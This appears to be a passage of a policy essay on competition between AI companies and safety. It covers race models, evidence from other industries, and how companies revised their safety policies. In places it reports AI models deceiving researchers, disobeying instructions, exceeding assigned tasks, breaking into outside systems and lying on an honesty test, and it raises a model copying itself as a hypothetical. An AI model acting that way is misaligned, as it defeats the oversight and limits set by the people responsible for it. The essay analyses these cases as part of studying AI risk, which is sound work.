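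Companies can also wait longer than is good for them. Suppose tests catch only three quarters of unsafe models, and the first company to release keeps 55% of the market. Suppose also that the two companies' models are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 60% chance that they are unsafe. If neither company releases early, each expects $6.9 million. If both do, each expects $10 million. If only one does, it expects $2 million, while the other learns from the result and expects $18 million. Each company expects more from waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait and expect less than if both had released early.

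That is too much waiting only from the companies' point of view. Choi and colleagues find that if a disaster would do far more harm than the companies would have to pay for, and the two periods count about equally, society does best when nobody releases early. Learning by releasing a model also works only if withdrawing it ends the harm. Withdrawing a chatbot that gives bad advice mostly does this, but a model that has copied itself onto other people's computers is much harder to withdraw.

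### A race with dates

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three AI companies. It covers the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. If all three race, each spends 50%, and in the model the period lasts 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, it lasts 69 months with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

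All of these figures are assumptions or results calculated from assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about advanced AI. He assumed the 50% and set the reward for being early at the level that would make three companies choose it. The 69 months and the 6% follow from those inputs and from further assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results. The rule behind them is also extreme, since companies would spend only 0.06% of their computing power on capability research. A milder rule that allowed at most 12 months of delay would leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

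Delay helps in this model because safety knowledge builds up over time. Each month of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by about 8%. But delay also exposes people for longer to AI models that are already dangerous. If safety research produced no knowledge, the racing companies would not slow down at all, and the common rule would not require any delay.

Gan calculates how much safety a company must gain before it will accept one more month of delay. He measures this by the fall in cumulative hazard, which is roughly the sum of all the monthly risks. Under the common rule, a fall of 0.25 percentage points is just enough to make up for receiving the profits a month later. A company deciding alone requires 0.75 points, because it counts only a third of the danger its speed creates and the other two companies bear the rest. Its desire to beat its rivals to the prize adds another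 7.5 points, so a racing company accepts a month's delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by about 8.3 points.

The contest for the prize and the shared hazard that each company partly ignores both speed up the race. How much of the extra risk comes from each depends on which we remove first. If we remove the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between 75% and the chance under the common rule. If we first make each company count all the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Each force strengthens the other, because a company that ignores two thirds of the danger reacts three times as strongly to any reward for speed.

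Gan repeated the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed:

| | 75% case | 25% case |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

On average, the contest matters more than the shared hazard in the 75% case and less in the 25% case. Below about 12%, the calculation no longer works, because companies would race at least this fast even without a contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. Those surveys didn't ask about a full-speed race, which should be riskier, but a reader who agrees with their estimates has little reason to accept that the contest is the main cause.

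With the prize and the other inputs unchanged, two companies race more slowly than three, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%, but it rises to 81% with four companies, which race as fast as they can. In Gan's model, an extra company adds no danger merely by existing, so the higher risk comes from faster racing. In a related model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, the industry also puts more of its resources into speed when there are more companies.

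Gan finds, surprisingly, that companies would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published every capability finding immediately, because no company could get ahead and each one's research would make everyone's models more dangerous, including its own. In practice, companies would publish late or hold back some findings, and foreign rivals would read what they did publish. Gan also treats catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so the model leaves out criminals and terrorists who could use the published work.

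### One careful company and a voluntary accord

In Gan's model, if one of the three companies adopts the pace of the common rule by itself, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Most of it comes from the careful company's own AI models, since the chance would still have fallen to about 61% if the other two had not slowed at all.

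Because of its restraint, the careful company finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from 33% to about 1%. Its rivals might not slow down at all. If the prize were smaller compared with the rest of a company's value, they would speed up in response to a little restraint. The result also depends on each company accounting for a third of the danger. If one company's models were much more dangerous than the others', its restraint would reduce the danger far more.

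On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies joined the President in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Five develop AI models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta), and the sixth, Nvidia, makes chips. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, to have an internal team check that the controls work, to hire an outside auditor and to set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties or limit on speed.

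Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster. It could reduce the danger by getting companies to do more safety work. If all three raised the share of their computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. Part of the benefit would be lost because the companies would race harder, using all of the remaining 75% for capability research. If they did the same amount of safety work under a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%.

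A fall from 75% to 54% would still be a great achievement for a voluntary agreement, but the accord doesn't require companies to spend five times as much on safety. Gan's model also can't be used to predict how well the audits will work. An auditor who finds a dangerous fault in an AI system and persuades the company to shelve it could prevent a disaster without changing anyone's research budget. But even if Congress wrote all four promises into law, each company could still choose its own speed.

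## Evidence on whether competition lowers safety

The race models assume that a company can get ahead by doing less safety work, and that it has a reason to when a rival is rushing. This is hard to test on frontier AI companies because there are only a handful, and all of them face rivals, so there is no market with little competition to compare them with. But researchers have studied scientists, credit rating agencies, airlines and nuclear plants under more and less competition. Some of their results suggest that competition does harm, and others suggest that it helps.

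### Rushing to be first

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets more credit than the second. Teams deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data. The scores depend on the quality of the team's work, not the importance of the protein, so researchers can use them to study how rushing affects quality.

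In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) examined 20,434 protein structures, each the first determined for its protein. They predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only facts known in advance, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers had already discussed it. Ordinary university and company laboratories produced 16,215 of the structures. Among these, teams raced to solve about 10% of the promising proteins (those at the 90th percentile of predicted citations), compared with 6% of the unpromising ones (at the 10th percentile). Teams finished the promising structures about two and a half months sooner, and those structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure into the bottom quarter.

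Hill and Stein tested whether the gap arises because important proteins are harder to work on. Allowing for each protein's size, a good guide to difficulty, shrank the gap by only about a tenth. They also looked at publicly funded groups that aim to map as many kinds of protein as possible and publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. On unpromising proteins, the quality of these groups' structures matched that of ordinary laboratories. Their quality also fell as proteins became more promising, but by much less. The difference between the two declines, 0.4 standard deviations, is the preferred estimate of competition's effect on quality.

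A more direct comparison gives a weaker result. Structures that turned out to be in a race were not measurably worse than the others. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the race they fear, which records of actual races measure poorly. That would fit the earlier argument that people act on what they expect, whether or not they are right. But it can't fully explain the result, because projects in actual races did finish about five months sooner, and a poor measure of fear should have weakened the link with speed about as much as the link with quality.

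Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results, telling some that a rival was almost certainly working on the same thing and others that almost certainly nobody was. Among the 309 who completed the survey, those with a rival expected to take 11 months, and those without expected to take 17. But those with a rival planned only slightly fewer checks before submitting the paper, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of six precautions. For the most important precautions, such as repeating key experiments, the drop was between 5% and 10%. Most of the time saved must therefore have come from elsewhere, perhaps from putting other projects aside. Researchers in most other fields gave similar answers, though fewer than one in ten of those contacted replied, and people may not behave as they say they would.

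Scientists seem to rush even though losing a race does not ruin them. Hill and Stein (2025) find in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that a team beaten to publication receives 21% fewer citations. The damage from rushing can also mostly be repaired, whereas an AI release that ends in catastrophe cannot be redone. Later teams of scientists usually produced a better structure, at a cost of about $120,000 each, and Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion.

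### Competing for a customer who wants a good grade

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and usually the borrower pays for the rating. An agency can therefore please its customer by being lenient, just as New York's garages could by passing cars that polluted too much. The investors who rely on the rating bear the cost.

For decades, Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the American credit rating market. A third agency, Fitch, then grew quickly. Its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used the fact that Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), the two older agencies' ratings were 0.19 of a step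 higher on average, equivalent to raising one firm in five by a step. The effect fell to about one firm in nine when Becker and Milbourn compared each firm only with itself over time and allowed for changes in its finances.

The ratings also seemed to become less informative. In industries where Fitch had a small share, firms with a "speculative" rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with a safer one, compared with 2.2 times where Fitch had a large share. Becker and Milbourn think the reason is reputation. A strict agency loses some business now but earns trust that increases its profits later, so if competition reduces those future profits, the agency has less reason to be strict.

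This finding is in dispute. Fitch did not grow at random, and the industries where it did well may have differed in other ways. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, accounted for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings. Research on government debt is also mixed. Vu, Alsakka and ap Gwilym (2021), in *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, found that the two older agencies gave higher ratings after Fitch expanded but lower ratings after DBRS, another newcomer, expanded.

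Becker and Milbourn also point out that other researchers found competition helped among stock analysts. The investors who use analysts' forecasts pay for them indirectly, and a short-term forecast soon proves right or wrong. A bond, by contrast, may have ten or twenty years to run when an agency first rates it. Outside auditors of AI models look more like rating agencies, because under the White House accord each company hires its own auditor, and years may pass before anyone learns that an auditor was wrong to call a model safe.

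### Airlines and nuclear plants

In 1978 Congress ended the US government's control over airline routes and fares, but the FAA kept its power over safety. The accident rate kept falling, as it had before, even though airlines began to compete hard on price and some people expected them to save money on maintenance and training.

Airline deregulation did not cause a disaster, but it could still have slowed improvements in safety. Aircraft and navigation were getting better anyway, and nobody can observe how safe flying would have been in the same years under the old rules. The economist Nancy Rose compared airlines and found that those with lower profits tended to have more accidents, with the strongest link among smaller airlines. Poor management could explain part of this, since it can both lose money and cause accidents. But if financial strain does make an airline less safe, competition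 could make the losing airlines more dangerous even while the industry as a whole becomes safer.

Nuclear power is a better comparison because only some plants were sold. American reactors once belonged to utilities whose regulators set prices and let them earn a return on their investment, almost regardless of how efficiently they ran. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to companies that had to compete for buyers. The nuclear regulator commissioned Bier, Joosten and colleagues to study how deregulation might affect safety.

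In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Hausman compared changes in several safety measures at nuclear reactors that utilities sold and at those they kept. Safety improved after the sales, and the sold reactors also produced more electricity. In an article for general readers, Hausman wrote more cautiously that safety had not got worse and may have improved.

The suggested explanation is that managers in a competitive market gain by avoiding incidents. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells its electricity for $40 a megawatt-hour brings in $960,000 each day it runs, so a fault that shuts it for a month costs nearly $29 million. An owner whose regulator guarantees a return may be able to pass much of that loss on to customers, while an owner in a competitive market can't.

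The sales changed more than the level of competition, however. Few utilities had owned more than one or two reactors, while some of the buyers put together large fleets and could spread good practice among them. Utilities also didn't choose at random which reactors to sell. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) found that the effect of opening electricity markets on how reliably reactors ran varied greatly between countries, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada. American plants also ran much more reliably than those in other rich countries, including some that had opened their markets earlier and more fully, so competition can't be the only thing that helped.

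The worst accidents are too rare for this kind of study to detect a change in their risk. Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic accident each year. Over ten years, the 48 reactors together would have a 4.7% chance of at least one. If the sales had doubled the risk, the chance would be 9.2%, so in both cases there would most likely be no catastrophe. Researchers have to count smaller incidents instead and assume that the risk of a large one rises and falls with their number. That assumption is plausible for faults that interrupt production, but less plausible for weaknesses that cause no problems until the plant fails.

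### An AI race in a laboratory game

Fernández Domingos and Han ran an experiment on an AI race, with members of the public in place of companies. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each person played a company competing with one other company for "technological supremacy". A race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a one in five chance of being the last.

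If both players chose Safe in a round, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. These amounts were small compared with the prize of 100 units (£2), which went to the player who had advanced furthest. Tied players split it. A winner who suffered a setback lost everything, and the risk of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe.

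In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, a player who always chooses Unsafe has a 90% risk of a setback. Two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 units each, while two who always choose Unsafe tie but can expect only about 7 each. However, a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who never does will win outright with only a 10% risk of a setback, and can expect 99 units. Players therefore have little reason to choose Unsafe in every round, but each has good reason to choose it slightly more often than the other.

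From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 58% of the time on average. They chose it 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no visible difference, even though the expected payoff for two players who always chose Unsafe fell from 27 units to 7.

Fernández Domingos and Han emphasise the effect of falling behind, but the evidence for it is thin. In their fullest analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, being one more step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, enough to move a player from a 50% chance to 57%. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, those further ahead seemed more likely to choose Unsafe again.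 Analyses that didn't separate these situations found no clear effect of position. There is much stronger evidence that players tend to copy a rival's last choice.

Every player in the game had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition made anyone take more risks. Some players might have chosen Unsafe just as often without a rival, because it paid more in every round. A follow-up could test this by having some people develop the technology alone for a fixed reward, with the same risks.

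Companies also differ from the players. A player who chose Unsafe endangered only their own winnings, while an AI company endangers many other people, so companies may accept more risk than the players did. But players had two minutes for each choice and a few pounds at stake. A company has months, expert staff and billions of dollars to lose, and its executives may take a 90% risk of losing everything far more seriously. The winner of the game also took nearly all the money, and players might have been more careful if second place had paid well. I would trust the experiment as evidence that people in a contest like this respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves, but not as a measure of how strongly companies do.

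### What separates the cases

The cases differ in whether a regulator sets a minimum level of safety, whether people can see failures and trace their causes, how much of the reward goes to whoever is first, and whether a failure costs the firm revenue. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

| | Minimum set by a regulator | Failures visible and traceable | First takes most of the prize | Failure costs revenue | Apparent effect of competition |
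|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines after 1978 | Strong | Yes | No | Yes, after a crash | No general rise in accidents |
| US nuclear plants | Strong | Mostly | No | Yes, at once | Safety the same or better |
| Protein structures | Weak | Yes, through public scores | Partly | Little | Worse work on promising proteins |
| Credit ratings | Weak | Only after years | No | Late, if at all | Disputed, perhaps more lenient |
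| Frontier AI | Weak | Some are | Unclear | Some do | Not known |

Four industries are too few to show which condition matters most, especially since the two with strong regulators are also the two where failures cost the most revenue. But they do show that rushing doesn't require a prize that goes mostly to the winner, since scientists rush for a modest advantage. Visible quality isn't enough to prevent rushing either, because scientists rush even though anyone can look up their scores in the Protein Data Bank. A regulator also isn't enough when a firm can hide a problem from it, as New York's garages and Boeing did.

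Minimum safety standards are weaker for frontier AI than for airlines and nuclear plants. The White House accord is voluntary, and American AI companies face no rules as detailed as those for aircraft and reactors. This is partly because engineers understand why wings crack much better than why a model misbehaves, so it is harder to write a test that a safe model would pass and a dangerous one would fail. If strong minimum standards kept airlines safe after 1978, the airlines' record gives little reason to expect AI to stay safe under competition.

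A company has less reason to prevent harm if it expects nobody to trace the harm back to it. Users noticed within days that GPT-4o had begun to flatter them, and investigators traced the break-in at Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents, but misuse is harder to trace. Investigators of a cyberattack may not know whether the attacker used AI, let alone which company's model, whereas after a plane crash they have wreckage and flight recorders and know who built the plane.

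It is uncertain how much of the reward goes to the first company. Customers can switch to a better model within days, and the leading companies have overtaken one another several times, which suggests that a company loses little by falling behind once. But the large cloud companies are investing as if only a few firms will dominate, and some people in the industry believe that the first company to automate AI research will stay ahead permanently. Even if they are wrong, the protein evidence suggests that a much smaller advantage could make companies hurry.

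AI differs most from nuclear power in how failures affect revenue. A reactor that develops a fault often has to shut down, and its owner stops earning money from it. An AI company also loses money from faults that paying customers notice, but a model that has just helped a criminal can keep serving millions of paying customers. At its third-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic would lose about $1.3 billion if an incident forced it to switch off all its models for a week. A loss like that would give it the same reasons to be careful as a reactor owner, but most misuse of a model doesn't interrupt service.

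## What AI companies promised and what they did under competition

The leading American AI companies have all publicly promised to hold back models whose risks their safeguards can't adequately control. They made most of these promises before anyone knew when a delay would become necessary or what they would lose by delaying. Their actions since then are some evidence of whether companies can restrain themselves while they compete.

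A company sets out these promises in a frontier safety policy, which lists the dangers the company will test for, the level of capability at which each becomes serious, and the safeguards it must have before it goes further. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major American companies promised world leaders that they would keep to their policies.

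OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model has "High" capability in biology if it could give real help to someone with basic training who wants to make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If a model could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, its capability is "Critical", and OpenAI must stop developing it until the company has worked out what safeguards would be enough. OpenAI wrote these rules, and it also runs the tests and decides whether it has passed. A group of its safety leaders reviews the results and makes a recommendation, then the company's leadership decides, with oversight from a committee of the board.

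### What makes a promise credible

Outsiders have reason to rely on a company's promise if they can see whether the company keeps it, if breaking it would cost the company more than keeping it, or if someone else can enforce it. Suppose a promised delay would cost a company $5 billion in profit, and getting caught breaking the promise would cost it $8 billion in lost customers and staff. At a 50% chance of getting caught, the expected cost of breaking the promise is $4 billion, so the company breaks it. At a 90% chance, it is $7.2 billion, so the company waits. If a court could order the delay, these amounts would hardly matter.

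But the company can also change the promise. If openly revising the promise with a reasonable explanation costs only $1 billion in lost trust, the company will revise it, even if it would certainly be caught breaking it. Anthropic publishes the old versions of its policy, most of them with the changes marked, so readers can see what it has dropped, but they can't stop it from dropping more.

The law adds little so far. California's SB 53 requires AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic takes in that much in about eight minutes. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with it, and the detailed promises in its main policy remained voluntary. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the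 new document as much thinner than the main policy and says it requires no particular safeguards.

### Companies as judges of their own compliance

Gallagher draws on the records of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks when AI companies change or violate their safety policies. In August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

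In February 2026 Google released an update to a version of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the standard version. Google's policy calls for new safety evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". Google first said its evaluations of the older model covered the update, and later said it had done additional evaluations.

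OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in the same month and rated it High in cybersecurity. It admitted that its safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself might not appear to meet its framework's standard. It said the wording was ambiguous and that the standard applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another commentator, thought the wording was clear. OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework, whose description of the cybersecurity risk mentions such autonomy. But the requirement beside that description doesn't mention it, and applies to any model rated High that OpenAI uses widely inside the company.

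In these cases, companies interpreted unclear rules, and some fairly clear ones, in their own favour. The cases are weaker evidence of the effect of competition, because none of the three companies cited competition from a rival as its reason. OpenAI and Anthropic did mention rivals when they rewrote their policies.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a section to its Preparedness Framework on what it would do if another company released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that in this case "we may adjust our requirements." To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a system, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, "in order to avoid a race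 to the bottom on safety."

OpenAI's reason is that its safeguards achieve less once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Suppose the yearly chance of a biological attack is 1%, and an unprotected OpenAI model would raise it to 5%. Safeguards then prevent four percentage points of risk. If a rival's unprotected model has raised the chance to 5%, an unprotected OpenAI model might raise it only to 5.5%. The safeguards are as burdensome as before but now prevent only half a percentage point of risk.

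But if five companies reason this way, and each adds half a percentage point that it considers too small to matter, the chance of an attack rises from 5% to 7.5%. And if one company is careless, all the others could respond by lowering their safeguards almost to its level without breaking such a rule.

According to Fortune (2025), the clause was one of the main targets of the framework's critics. The Decoder noted that the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews. OpenAI would have to announce any use of the clause, but its safety group can also consider rivals' models when judging whether ordinary safeguards are good enough, and the framework doesn't require a special announcement for that.

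### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made a stronger promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, regardless of what its rivals did.

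The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 24 February 2026 separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is under control, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have their own risks under control, it will wait until its risk controls match theirs.

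Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is one of the most dangerous situations in the race models. A single careless competitor also cancels the second promise. If Anthropic had four competitors, and each had an independent 70% chance of proving that it was careful, the chance that all four would do so is only 24%.

Anthropic described its reason for weakening its promise as a collective action problem. It argued that if one company paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

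Anthropic (2026) gave several other reasons in the announcement:

- Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
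- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- Some of the safeguards that later levels seemed to call for might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had described the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, made another argument for changing it. Gallagher quotes him saying the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But if a test result can stop a company's main business, its testers have a strong reason to hope for a different result, so a weaker promise might produce more honest measurements.

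The new policy added duties that make Anthropic easier to observe but don't require it to wait. The company must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, have outside experts review the report in certain circumstances, and commission a yearly check that it has followed its procedures. It must also publish safety goals and grade its progress, though it says the goals are "not hard commitments".

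The old policy did some good by leading Anthropic to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company introduced these and other stricter safeguards in May 2025, at what it calls a reasonable cost. But that same month, it stopped requiring its security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. That may well be right, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a rule because it was mistaken or because it was about to become expensive.

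### The statement against Anthropic

The writers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would drop such policies once they became inconvenient. After the revision, Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told Axios that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives". He considered Anthropic the most striking case because it had talked the most about safety.

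The broadest criticism came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists the organisers' three charges: that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

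The signers included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Tegmark, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People who disagree so much about AI probably had different reasons for signing, and several signers run their own AI companies. The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledge is correct, but the word "quietly" is less fair because the company published the new policy with a long explanation.

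Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. They also report that Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion, the most ever. Nobody knows how much the company would have raised if it had kept the old promise, but nine months after the revision, investors do not seem to have punished it much for the change.

### Was competition the cause?

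Anthropic's explanation isn't enough to show that competition was the cause, because a company that wants to escape an expensive promise has good reason to blame its rivals. Some of Anthropic's other reasons would also apply to a company with no rivals, since its thresholds could still be vague and a pause would still cost it money.

The part of the promise that Anthropic kept is better evidence. Anthropic still promises to pause when it is so far ahead that waiting would not let a careless rival overtake it, and it dropped the promise for all other cases. We would expect this if it feared competition. If it had decided that pauses were useless, it would have had little reason to keep any of the promise. But the remaining promise may also require little of Anthropic, because it may never have clear evidence that nobody is close behind.

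Competition alone doesn't explain the timing. Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, when it made the promise, and in May 2025, when it put the stricter safeguards in place. By 2026 its models were closer to levels at which the old policy might have required a pause. Competition may have little effect on a promise until the promise becomes hard to keep.

Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* notes that the revision also came during Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration over military uses of its models. Political pressure might have contributed to the revision. Yet Anthropic still accepted the loss of government business in that dispute to uphold some of its principles. Its refusal to give in also seems to have won it customers, since its app rose to the top of Apple's download charts. A pause, by contrast, could have driven away any customer who wanted a better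 model.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI said the model had fallen slightly short on safety. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

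The next day, Sam Altman said OpenAI would also delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". If a company's shares don't trade publicly, its leaders can postpone a model without worrying about a fall in the share price.

Both decisions are evidence that competitive pressure doesn't always determine what a company does, but neither left OpenAI short of products or money. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before. Basu notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so its customers waited only weeks longer than planned for a new flagship. When announcing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model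 behaves as its makers intend.

Public alarm after the summer's break-ins could explain much of this caution. Suppose an early release would earn OpenAI $1 billion and carry a 5% chance of another serious incident. If an incident in the spring would have cost the company $5 billion, the expected loss was $250 million, and releasing made sense. If public alarm had raised that cost to $40 billion by September, the expected loss was $2 billion, and OpenAI would have shelved the model even if its leaders cared no more about safety than before.

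OpenAI's earlier decisions fit this explanation. It released the flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025 despite its testers' doubts, and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 despite the uncertainty about its safeguards, but it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the summer. It may also have shelved the model because it had learned from the GPT-4o episode, after which it promised to block releases over bad behaviour, or because the test results were worse, since a model that deceives researchers is more worrying than one that flatters users. Better evidence would be whether OpenAI holds back a finished model in a year when AI safety is not in the news.

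### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was a response to the same incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. By then Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into outsiders' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

The accord's four layers are a company's own controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the controls should also keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways, and that the board committee should ensure the company fixes any faults. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", though it sets no penalties. Safety advocates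 replied that morally binding is not the same as enforceable, according to *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026).

Supporters saw it as an advantage that the accord was voluntary. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, more cautious, called the accord only "a start". Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

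The outside auditor is probably the most useful part of the accord. OpenAI's 2025 framework promised independent testing of a model's capabilities only if the company thought it warranted, and only "when available and feasible". The accord calls for an auditor without those exceptions. An auditor can notice when a company interprets a rule too generously, as critics say OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, so the public may never hear about a fault the board decides to tolerate. The accord also doesn't limit speed, so Gan expects the race to continue.

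Voluntary pacts can have some effect. After the Seoul summit, even xAI produced a safety policy, though the full version came six months late, and a week after that xAI released a model that exceeded its own limit. According to the new accord, it may eventually make sense to write its measures into law. Tegmark thinks the companies should have pushed for such laws much earlier, and that the race might not have escalated if they had.

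## Making companies pay for risk through liability, insurance, taxes and subsidies

A law can order companies to be careful, or it can make the risky option more expensive and let them choose. In the two-company game, a company gains 18 by being fast if its rival is careful and 16 if its rival is fast. If the government charges 20 for being fast, each company does better by being careful whatever its rival does, so neither pays the charge. A charge of 17 would slow only one of them, because being fast would still gain a company 1 against a careful rival but lose it 1 against a fast one. The government could also pay each company 20 for being careful, but that would cost it 40 every time.

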